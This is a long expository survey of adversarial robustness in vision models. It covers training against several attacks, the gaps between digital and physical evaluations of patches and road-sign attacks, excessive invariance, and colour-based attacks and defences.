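Training on every known attack at once is difficult because each attack uses a different set of alterations. Han's pattern consists of up to 100 dots, each with a position and a colour, and can spread over the whole picture. Liu's rotation has three angles and changes which side of an object the camera sees. A program that searches only the contents of a rectangle will never produce a rotated view, such as a cup lying on its side.

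If no single set contains the others, the program has to search each one, which takes more computation. Suppose a defender trains against four attacks with ten search steps for each. Training on only the worst of the four results for each image takes about 4 × 10 + 1 = 41 forward and backward passes per batch, compared with 11 for one attack, or nearly four times as much computation.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured a larger difference. On CIFAR-10, training against four attacks together took 61.1 hours, compared with 8.7 hours for one of them, partly because some of the attacks take longer to compute.

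The four attacks were all digital. Two changed pixels within a norm bound, one with an L2 limit of 0.5 and the other with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The third slightly warped the image, and the fourth slightly shifted its colours. Like many physical attacks, warping and recolouring fall outside the usual norm bounds.

Training against one attack can also reduce resistance to another. Dai's group simulated a defender who first trains a model against L2 changes, then three times learns of a new attack and updates the model against that attack alone. The table gives accuracy after each round. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four attacks on it.

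| Latest training | Clean | L2 | Warping | L∞ | Recolouring | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Then warping | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| Then L∞ | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Then recolouring | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

Training the model to resist warping lowered its accuracy against L2 changes by 24 points, and the next round of training undid most of its resistance to warping. After four rounds, it withstood every attack on only 2.5% of images, hardly better than at the start. Its accuracy on unaltered images had recovered to 90.4%, so an engineer who checked only those images and the newest attack would have seen nothing wrong.

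The conflict between defending against stickers and defending against small pixel changes seems just as hard to avoid. In 2024, Shua's group knew of no defence that protects one model against both. They produced a separate set of redesigned signs for each attack, so a road authority would have to choose which one to resist.

### Adding attacks without losing earlier ones

Dai and colleagues propose continual robust training, in which the defender trains a model against known attacks, deploys it, and briefly updates it whenever a new attack appears. They set a looser limit on the model's loss under attack for a short grace period after a new attack is discovered, and a stricter limit once the defender has had time to update.

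To keep earlier gains, the update has to include old attacks. One option is to run every known attack on each image and train on the most damaging result. Croce and Hein's method takes less computation because it uses a single attack per batch, choosing more often the attacks that currently cause the most errors.

Dai's group added a penalty on the distance between the model's scores for the original image and the altered one. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES but uses the straight-line distance between raw scores.

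1. Suppose the loss rises or falls by at most M for each unit that the scores move.
2. If attack A moves the scores by at most a on average, the loss under A is at most M × a above the loss on unaltered images. If attack B moves them by at most b, the loss under B is at most M × b below it.
3. The loss under A can therefore exceed the loss under B by at most M × (a + b), plus a small allowance for estimating these distances from a finite sample.

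With M = 1, a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the two losses differ by at most 0.8. Smaller values of a and b bring the losses closer together, so a model that resists one attack should do nearly as well against the other.

A defender who knows only attack A can penalise a but cannot directly control b, so the argument gives no guarantee against unknown attacks. In the experiment, the penalty helped anyway. After training against L2 changes alone, accuracy against warping was 48.2% with the penalty and 2.1% without it, and accuracy against any of the four attacks was 31.3% instead of 1.2%. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points, but the first round of training took 17.2 hours instead of 8.7. The effect also depends on the penalty's weight. In a separate comparison at half the weight, accuracy against warping was only 17.4%.

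The next table compares ways of covering all four attacks. The hours for sequential methods are the sum of the four rounds.

| Method | Clean | Average over four attacks | Any of the four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, worst attack for each image | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| All at once, one random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| One after another, worst known attack | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
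| One after another, one attack per batch | 86.6% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| One after another, one attack per batch, with penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

Training on the attacks one after another came within about 1.5 points of the best result in less than half the time. The case for the penalty is weaker than the last two rows suggest, because updating on the worst known attack without a penalty took the same total time and did slightly better when the attacker could choose any of the four. The penalty did give 4 points more clean accuracy and better protection against attacks that had not appeared yet. Dai and colleagues also report that on two other datasets, training on everything from scratch did better than sequential updating.

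At best, 37% of images withstood an attacker who could use any of the four attacks. Most of the loss comes from the L∞ attack. The model trained with the penalty scored 68.1% against L2 changes, 58.5% against warping, 72.4% against recolouring and 36.4% against L∞ changes. Its accuracy when the attacker could choose among all four was only 1.5 points below its L∞ score, so nearly every image that fell to another attack also fell to L∞. A model trained against L∞ changes alone withstood them on about 51% of images, so training against the other three as well lowered accuracy against L∞ by about 14 points.

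Accuracy falls much further when models face more attacks. Dai's group trained models on a single attack and tested them on twelve, including simulated snow, a kaleidoscope pattern and coarse pixelation. The model trained on L∞ changes averaged 48.7% accuracy over the twelve, but only 1.3% when the attacker could use any of them. A penalty based on random noise raised the 1.3% to 8.4%, the best result in the comparison, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.5% to 78.0% and accuracy against L∞ changes from 51.0% to 40.6%.

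Pixelation was the hardest single attack for that best model, at 26.6%, so most of the drop to 8.4% comes from different attacks fooling the model on different images. An attacker who can try several methods on a copy of the model and then choose one for each target can exploit this, but an attacker with only one lamp or one sticker can't.

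## Why are defences mostly tested on digital images, and what do such tests miss?

Most of the robust accuracies given so far come from altered image files. Han's team pointed a camera at model road signs, but the studies of rectangle training added their stickers with software or rendered whole scenes by computer. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* that research on attacks against vision-language models, a newer kind of model that takes in images and text together, is also almost exclusively digital.

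### Reasons for digital testing

A public ranking must give every entrant the same task, and a norm bound provides one. For RobustBench, a program can check whether an attack changed any colour value by more than 8 steps, and anyone can rerun the test on the same images. Nobody has an equally simple rule for which stickers or lamps an attack may use.

Attacks are also easier to compute on digital images. PGD can follow the gradient back through a network, but not through a printer, a lamp or a camera. Researchers can imitate these devices with differentiable formulas or search by trial and error. The search that Liu's group ran against the VLA model π0.5 needs up to 500 robot runs for one attack. At three minutes a run, that would take a real arm up to 25 hours, and adversarial training would have to repeat the search as the model changed.

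Physical results are also hard to compare. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, point out that research teams photograph patches from different angles and distances, in different light, and sometimes print them on different printers. They regard such experiments as proofs of concept, because each test takes so long that samples stay small. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) adds that many papers present isolated successes, which don't show where a patch stops working. Its protocol displays patches on a screen and uses life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting. This makes the test repeatable, but it misses the effects of printing.

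### How many trials a test needs

Sample size limits what a physical test can detect. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with an observed one. If a model succeeds in a share s of n trials, the 95% interval contains every rate p for which

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard deviation of the observed share due to chance alone if the true rate is p. The factor 1.96 sets the range that covers 95% of outcomes.

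With 5,000 correct answers on 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 49.0% to 51.0%, about one point either way. With 40 successes in 80 robot trials, the interval for the success rate is 39.3% to 60.7%, about 11 points either way. Narrowing that to one point either way would take about 9,600 trials, or 480 hours at three minutes each.

A simpler formula puts the observed share s under the square root instead of p. It works well for large samples but gives an interval of zero width if a robot fails none of its 80 trials. In that case, the Wilson interval includes true failure rates of up to 4.6%.

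Comparing two models needs even more data. If two models have the same true success rate near 50% and each gets 80 robot trials, their measured rates will differ by more than about 15 points in one comparison out of 20. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, averaging the weights during PGD training raised robust accuracy by 6 points, and 80 trials per model could easily be too few to detect a gain of that size.

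The confidence interval also assumes that the trials are independent. Neighbouring frames of a video show nearly the same view, so 500 frames of one sign contain less information than 500 separate photographs. Even a narrow interval applies only to the kind of image tested. A test with ten thousand digitally pasted stickers can give a precise estimate that differs from what happens on a road.

### Four levels of test

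Tests differ in how much of the physical attack they include.

| Level of test | What the attacker changes | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded noise | Every pixel of the stored image, by a small amount | Stickers, lamps and all other changes to the scene |
| Digital patch | One region of the stored image, to any colour | Printing and the camera, and often angle and lighting |
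| Rendered or simulated scene | An object or light in a computer model of the scene | Any physical effect missing from the model |
| Photographed object or running system | A real object or a real lamp | Conditions that nobody tried |

Most adversarial training targets norm-bounded noise. Wu's eyeglasses and stop-sign stickers were digital patches, and Liu tested a defended VLA model in a simulated scene. Physical tests vary widely. Giving a classifier a photograph tests the effects of the printer and camera, but not how a moving car or robot combines many images over time and acts on the result.

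The word "physical" in a paper's title doesn't mean that its tests were physical. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested eleven models that locate people in images, using patches that an attacker could wear on a shirt. They rotated the patches by up to 20 degrees while designing them, changed their brightness by up to 10%, and favoured printable colours. However, they applied every patch digitally, without printing or photographing any, and they explain that "physical" describes the attacker they have in mind, not the test.

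Liang's group used a helpful control that physical tests could copy. A patch can hide a person simply by covering them, so the group first placed a plain grey square in the same position and counted only the images in which the model still found the person. On these images, the patches defeated the models between 9.2% and 78.3% of the time.

Changing only the photographs, to street scenes taken from a vehicle, lowered the same patch's success rate against one detector from 65.3% to 38.7% and raised another patch's rate against a vision-language model from 20.1% to 39.7%. Results from tests at the same level can therefore differ by about 20 points or more.

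### Patches rendered onto real road signs

Hingun and colleagues built the REAP benchmark to combine the size of a digital test with more realistic conditions. It contains 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs, and a program adapts an adversarial patch to each sign.

1. It finds the outline of the sign and marks reference points on it, usually four, which show the angle from which the camera saw it.
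2. It compares the sign's pixel values with those of a clean reference picture to estimate two numbers, a contrast α and a brightness β.
3. It warps the patch to the angle of the sign and replaces each pixel value P with αP + β.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a white pixel (1) becomes 0.6 and a black pixel (0) becomes 0.1. The patch loses half its contrast, as it might on a sign in shade. Each operation has a gradient, so an attacker can still optimise the patch with PGD.

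The researchers checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a patch. The rendered pixel values differed from the photographed ones by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rendered image is much closer to a photograph than an image with a plain pasted square is, but it is still an approximation.

They then designed one patch for each type of sign and tested three object detectors. An attack counted as successful if a detector that had found the unaltered sign missed the patched one or named the wrong type. For comparison, they ran the same test on a simple simulation common in earlier papers. It places one clean drawing of each sign on random backgrounds and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The table gives attack success rates. The small patch measures 10 by 10 inches, and the large one consists of two rectangles of 10 by 20 inches.

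| Detector | Small patch, simple simulation | Small patch, REAP | Large patch, simple simulation | Large patch, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
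| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simple simulation overstated the attack's success for every detector and patch size. The types of sign most vulnerable in the simulation were also often not the most vulnerable in REAP. Lighting explains much of the difference. When Hingun's group left out the lighting adjustment, the attack success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 points for Faster R-CNN.

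The simple simulation also understated the value of a defence. In it, adversarial training on patches lowered the small patch's success rate against YOLOF only from 88.6% to 73.4%. In REAP, the same training lowered the rate from 38.9% to 12.7%, a reduction of about two thirds.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than earlier work suggested, but their figures support this best for small patches. Large patches still succeeded against undefended detectors more than 80% of the time. The large patches are close in size to the stickers that Eykholt's team put on a stop sign, so REAP's results are consistent with that study's high success rates.

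The results for adversarial training also need some caution. Designing a separate patch for each sign raised the small patch's success rate against the defended Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%. The defended DINO detected signs more reliably with small patches than without, and the researchers suspect it overfitted to some patches. They ask for further work before anyone relies on this finding. The training also lowered detection scores on unaltered images by about 5 points.

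### What printing and photographing change

REAP still adds its patches in software, and printing a patch can weaken it much further. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed ones lowered it only to 0.90. The printer changed the colours, and the pixel values in the camera images fluctuated even under controlled conditions.

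Correcting the colours in software may not close the gap between digital and physical tests. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) compared an original digital patch with a simple digital imitation of its printed version. The two performed about equally in the same position, which contradicted the results in real scenes.

An attack's success on digital images also does not show which models it will fool through a camera. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them. One classifier, trained on American signs, had classified the digital version of one such sign as "speed limit 45" with 99.99% confidence. In front of the camera, the attack never fooled this classifier, but a network of the same design trained on German signs gave the attacker's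 intended answer every time.

The choice of model mattered as much as whether the test was digital or physical. Pavlitska's group tested eight network designs digitally, and the easiest to fool was the small one that Eykholt's team had attacked first. Many later papers used the same network, so their success rates may not apply to other networks.

A digital result is not always the worst case, although such losses can make it seem so. *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of about a thousand photographs of printed patches, describes digital performance as an upper threshold that real conditions reduce. If digital results were always the worst case, a defender could test digitally and know that the real threat was no greater.

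The measurements in *AdvScene*, a framework developed by Yuan and Zhang, contradict it. They printed patches meant to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer and attached them to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 pictures of each scene, estimated the camera's position for every photograph, and made two digital versions of the same view. In one, they warped the flat patch to fit the viewing angle and pasted it in. In the other, they placed the patch in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, made from photographs of the real place. The table gives the attack success rate for each.

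| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographed | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
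| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All photographs | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Overall, the pasted patch overstated the attack's success rate by 6.5 percentage points, but it understated the rate in six of the eight groups. Beyond 3 metres and nearly head-on, for example, the pasted patch succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 24.7% for the real one in photographs. Close up and from the side, the pasted patch succeeded 59.9% of the time, while the real one almost never did.

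The reconstructed scene matched the overall rate to within a point, but some of its errors cancelled out. Beyond 3 metres, it overstated the attack by about 15 to 17 points, because the object fills few pixels at that distance and small reconstruction errors matter more. Yuan and Zhang therefore limit their main conclusions to shorter distances. Seven objects and one classifier are also a small basis for general claims about distance or angle.

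Within those limits, a reconstruction can cover far more views than a camera team can. Yuan and Zhang rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 other scenes. Patches worked best near the view they were designed for and weakened as the camera moved away. The framework doesn't vary the lighting, weather or motion blur, so it can't replace a test with a real lamp or shadow.

### Commercial traffic-sign systems

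A car may read a sign correctly even if its classifier misreads a photograph of it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from among the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The attacks aimed to make the cars miss a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. Car makers don't publish their sign-recognition models, so the researchers designed stickers using public ones and tested them against the cars.

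Wang's group tested 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car. Only two had any effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The 95% Wilson interval for 2 out of 30 is 1.8% to 21.3%, although the combinations overlap and so are not independent. Poor copies of the attacks probably don't explain the gap, because when the group repeated the attacks on the public models from the original papers, it got success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with the published 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

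Some attacks, however, worked every time against particular functions of particular cars. For one of these, the original paper had reported less than 20% success when transferring the attack between models. A low average success rate therefore doesn't mean that the owner of an affected car is safe.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the difference to a feature they call spatial memorisation. Once the system detects a sign, it remembers the sign's type and location until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it.

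Suppose a car's system remembers any sign it detects and has 20 independent chances to detect one. If stickers hide a real sign with a probability of 90% each time, the probability that they hide it all 20 times is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. A fake sign that fools the system only 10% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of fooling it at least once.

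These figures only illustrate the effect, because consecutive images look alike and so real detections are not independent. When Wang's group recalculated earlier results with the memory included, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. Tests on single images therefore exaggerate the danger of hiding attacks for these cars and can understate the danger of fake signs.

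### Failures of a defence that digital tests miss

Digital tests can also hide a defence's weak points. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng and colleagues used 94,000 images with digital patches to compare defences for models that detect people. For a physical check, they printed 30 types of patch and took 540 frames with a phone from different distances and angles and under five light levels.

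The defences worked worst when the camera faced the patch within 30 degrees of straight on, where detection scores were 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. The defences worked better as the light got brighter. A single score from a digital test averages over such conditions or leaves them out.

Detection scores also don't measure how long a defence takes. PAD, which finds the patch and removes it, ranked second overall on the digital images but took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 30 miles an hour to travel about 400 metres.

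What a test misses also depends on which tasks it includes. Watanabe and colleagues found that training VLA models on images with altered colours lowered their success on tasks that depend on colour. A test without such tasks would miss this drop.

Digital tests can therefore overstate the threat from an attack or miss conditions in which a defence does badly, and no fixed correction converts a digital score into a physical one. A small physical test can still expose a large error. If a defended robot succeeds in 16 of 80 real trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 12.7% to 30.0%. That is enough to reject a simulated success rate of 80%, but the interval is too wide to choose between two defences whose success rates differ by a few points.

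## Why leave some features, such as colour, out of the perturbation?

Watanabe's group found that training VLA models on altered colours made them worse at tasks that depend on colour, as expected from the min-max objective. Adversarial training alters an input but keeps its label, so the model learns to ignore whatever changed. This is useful when the change is pixel noise or a sticker, but harmful when the altered feature determines the answer.

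### Two balls and a road sign

Suppose a robot is told to "pick the red ball", and every scene contains a red ball and a blue ball that differ only in colour and position. Let q be the probability that the model picks the red ball in an unaltered scene, whichever side it is on. If the perturbation set includes every change of hue, the attacker can swap the two colours while the training label still marks the originally red ball as correct.

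1. The swapped image looks exactly like an unaltered scene with the red ball on the other side.
2. The model picks the ball that now looks red with probability q, so it picks the ball in the training label with probability 1 − q.
3. The attacker uses whichever version gives the higher loss, so the loss is the larger of −log q and −log(1 − q).
4. Training makes this loss as small as possible, which happens at q = 0.5.

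A model that picks the red ball 90% of the time has a worst-case loss of −log 0.1, or 2.30, while one that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69. Adversarial training therefore favours guessing, and the robot then fails half its tasks even when nobody attacks it. Extra data or a larger network would not help, because the same image appears with contradictory labels.

People would still recognise a blue stop sign by its eight sides and the word on it, so a model trained on recoloured stop signs loses a useful clue but keeps enough to identify the sign. On some other signs, colour decides the meaning. In much of Europe, a bicycle on a round sign with a red border means cycling is forbidden, while a bicycle on a round blue sign marks a cycle path.

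The perturbation set should therefore contain only changes that leave the correct answer the same. It can sometimes include small changes of hue. Red and blue are 120 degrees apart on the colour wheel, so each could shift by just under 60 degrees and still be closer to its original colour than to the other. For a red and an orange ball 30 degrees apart, the limit would be just under 15 degrees. Some training methods leave hue unperturbed, which is simpler and works for any pair of colours. However, the model is then not trained on altered hues for tasks where colour is irrelevant, such as "pick the ball on the left".

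### Models that keep an answer after it has become wrong

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) studies invariance-based attacks on image classifiers. In these attacks the correct answer changes but the model's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of the usual adversarial attack.

An extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer to every image. No perturbation can change its answer, so it resists every attack of the usual kind, but it is useless. Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a more realistic case, a classifier for handwritten digits that first turns each pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. This step removes most small perturbations, but it also removes faint strokes that a person can see, so an image that people read as a 4 can become identical to an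 image of a 1.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how often this happens in models trained for robustness. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models could resist large perturbations. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the test digit to look more like that image, within a fixed bound. The researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

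Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on the same new digit. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the program's alterations succeeded, compared with 88% of the hand-made ones. Another version of the program, which could change a few pixels by any amount, succeeded on 55% of its images and typically changed about 25 of the 784 pixels.

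The table shows how often several models agreed with people on the images whose digit had changed. The third model, Binary-ABS, converts pixels to black or white and compares the result with a learned model of each digit.

| Model | Few pixels changed, by any amount | Every pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Every pixel changed by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training with a bound of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
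| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The robust models' labels matched people's less often in every column. The middle column is based on a few dozen images at most, so its exact percentages are uncertain. A second experiment gives the trend better support. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models with increasing bounds, and the larger the bound, the less often a model's label changed when the digit had changed.

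Even a mathematical guarantee of robustness did not prevent the problem. One model was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the program altered within that bound, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof was sound, but it relied on the assumption that the original label was still correct after the change.

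Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem because a model can use a simple clue that works on the collected images but doesn't define the digit. In MNIST, for example, images with many bright pixels are often 8s, and this clue still works after changes of 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that training should vary features known to be irrelevant, so that the model can't use them as clues. When they added small rotations and shifts to the PGD training, the models agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended model did.

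Finding a distance measure that always matches human judgement is provably as hard as solving the classification task itself, because a program with such a measure could classify any new image by giving it the label of the nearest labelled one. A general formula is therefore unlikely to define the right perturbation set for every task, but an engineer who knows that a robot has to sort balls by colour can still exclude changes of hue from the set.

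These experiments used handwritten digits and changes far larger than 8/255. For colour photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. They also cite an image of a cat that looked like a shower curtain after a change of 16/255.

### Adversarially trained networks rely more on colour

Training against small pixel changes already leaves an image's overall colour almost intact. If models learn to rely on features the attacker can't alter, as in the task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, such training should make them rely more on colour. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) tested this by replacing each test image with a plain rectangle of its average colour.

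On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 8.0% of these rectangles correctly, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. Three adversarially trained networks scored 15.6% to 17.6%. During their training, the attacker could shift the average of any colour channel by at most 4 to 16 steps out of 255, depending on the network. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the difference was in the same direction but tiny. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.26%, and the adversarially trained versions scored 0.34% to 0.43%.

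These scores are too low for average colour to be the networks' main clue. A second test suggests that the difference can still matter in practice. Carletti and colleagues put a plain white, red, green or blue frame around each test image. On ImageNet, a frame five pixels wide covered less than 9% of the picture, but it lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks more than twice as much as that of ordinary ones. A frame also hides the edges of the picture and adds straight lines, so colour may not account for the whole drop. However, the adversarially trained networks' results varied more with the frame's colour, which is harder to explain unless they rely more on colour.

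The researchers suggest that adversarial training makes many of a network's internal signals redundant. This would leave less capacity for complex patterns and push the network towards simple features such as colour. They have not tested this explanation directly.

### Recolouring attacks

An obvious objection to leaving colour out of the perturbation is that an attacker can exploit any feature the model still relies on. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) showed this in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* by randomly shifting the hue and saturation of images while keeping their brightness value the same. People could still recognise the objects, but a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5.7%.

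*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) achieved a similar effect with much smaller changes. Its attack replaces each colour in the picture with a nearby one, makes the same replacement wherever that colour occurs, and changes similar colours in similar ways. Because shapes and shading stay consistent, each pixel can change by more than the usual bound without becoming conspicuous. In one version, the red, green and blue values could each move by about 25 steps out of 255. Changes of that size shift the hue of a vivid red such as (200, 30, 40) by less than 20 degrees, far too little to make it blue.

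Converting images to greyscale might seem a defence, because the model could not then use hue. The table shows the accuracy of networks that Laidlaw and Feizi tested on CIFAR-10 against their stronger version of the attack, which limits changes in a colour space designed to match human perception.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2% | 3.0% |
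| Undefended, greyscale images | 88.3% | 4.1% |
| Trained against recolouring | 88.7% | 45.8% |
| Trained against recolouring, greyscale images | 85.8% | 38.9% |
| Trained against pixel changes of up to 8/255 | 84.8% | 50.6% |

Greyscale conversion lowered clean accuracy by about four points and barely helped against the attack. The attack changes each colour's lightness as well as its hue, and the lightness changes survive the conversion. Adversarial training helped much more and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. It worked better on both measures with colour images than with greyscale ones. Training against small pixel changes protected even better than training against recolouring, so a model can resist slight colour shifts without training on them.

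Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, found a larger drop in accuracy than Laidlaw and Feizi did. Converting test images to greyscale lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on a set of larger photographs. The difference may be because Laidlaw and Feizi trained their network on greyscale images, whereas Aydin and colleagues mention no such retraining.

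The attack leaves brightness untouched and shifts only the colour information slightly sideways, so that colours spill over the edges of objects. Greyscale conversion should remove nearly all of this perturbation, since each pixel's brightness is unchanged. However, it lowers accuracy on all images, and an attacker can get round it by changing brightness too. For a robot told to find the red ball, greyscale would also remove the colour that the instruction refers to, a drawback that researchers have measured on robot policies.

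### Whether people notice

Recolouring is more of a danger if people nearby don't notice the changes needed to fool a model. Aydin and colleagues showed 77 people pairs of pictures side by side, with no time limit, and asked whether the second was the same as the first or slightly distorted. People answered "the same" for 77.5% of the pairs with a recoloured copy and 87.0% of the identical pairs, so most of the small colour shifts went unnoticed. The test used only ten photographs.

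*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, reached the opposite conclusion about stronger attacks. Its 346 participants rated photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and 196 of them rated images from three recolouring attacks. Each participant passed tests of colour vision and attention, then saw 50 real and 50 altered photographs. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a bound of 4/255, and used only photographs that this network classified correctly.

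| Attack | Share of images that fooled the network | Average rating of altered images | Average rating of real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv, the hue and saturation shift by Hosseini and Poovendran | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv, which recolours selected regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool, which applies realistic colours to each region | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

The researchers would have accepted an attack as unnoticeable if the two average ratings differed by no more than 0.2. The actual differences were between 2.0 and 2.7, so people easily noticed all three attacks, and the most successful attack was among the most conspicuous.

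The two human studies probably reached different results because they attacked different models, as Fazlija and colleagues suggest. Small shifts were enough to fool the ordinary networks in the first study, but the second attacked a network that resists small pixel changes, which may have forced larger ones. Participants in Fazlija and colleagues' study also knew that some images were altered and were looking for signs of it, whereas someone walking past a robot would pay less attention.

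These ratings only partly answer the objection. A strange colour only protects a system if somebody notices it and can intervene in time, and a lamp may look odd without seeming suspicious. The success rate of 92.2% also shows that training against small pixel changes provides little protection against strong recolouring. An automatic check might replace some of the human monitoring. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes images as input, rated 89% to 95% of the recoloured images as modified, but it failed to rate about 4% of the real ones as real. At 30 frames a second, that would be more than one false alarm a second.

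### Checking the answer against the colour

Colour can also serve as a separate check on the classifier. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built such a check for road signs in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*. Eykholt had led the earlier study of stickers on stop signs.

1. A simple program without a neural network finds the pixels that belong to the sign.
2. It labels each pixel red, yellow or blue according to the nearest hue, and takes a weighted vote to decide the sign's colour.
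3. It looks up which signs have that colour and compares them with the classifier's answer. If the sign is red and the classifier answers "keep left", which is a blue sign, the two disagree and the system can ask a person or take a cautious action.

The team used PGD with a bound of 8/255 to try to make a classifier mistake 3,021 images of stop signs for one of eight blue signs or a yellow one. Among the altered images that fooled the classifier, the colour check still found red in 93.5% of those aimed at blue signs and 95.3% of those aimed at yellow. Adding the check left accuracy on unaltered signs at 97.5%.

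The attack was designed only against the classifier, so these figures overstate the protection against someone who knows about the check. When Eykholt and colleagues shifted the colour channels of the same images by up to 8 steps, the colour check's answer stayed the same for only about 75% of the stop signs. The failures were mostly on dark or blurred images, and a more thorough search might find more. The check also can't detect an attack that makes the classifier mistake one red sign for another, such as "stop" for "do not enter", and the researchers did not design it for white signs, which have no distinct hue.

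A small perturbation can change the hue of a dark or pale colour much more than that of a vivid one. Changing each RGB value of the vivid red (200, 30, 40) by up to 8 steps shifts its hue by less than 6 degrees, while it would have to shift almost 60 degrees to reach the midpoint between red and blue. At a tenth of the brightness, the same red becomes (20, 3, 4), and 8 steps are enough to turn it into (12, 0, 12), which is exactly at that midpoint. A change of 8 steps can also turn the pale pink (200, 180, 180) into (192, 172, 188), a hue shift of 48 degrees.

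### When colour is safe to rely on

A vivid colour in good light is one of the safer features for a model to rely on against small digital changes, because such changes can't alter it much. The hue of a dark or pale object is easier to change, so a model that relies on it may be easy to mislead. Where colour is only one clue among several, as on a stop sign, engineers can include moderate colour changes in training and accept a small loss of clean accuracy.

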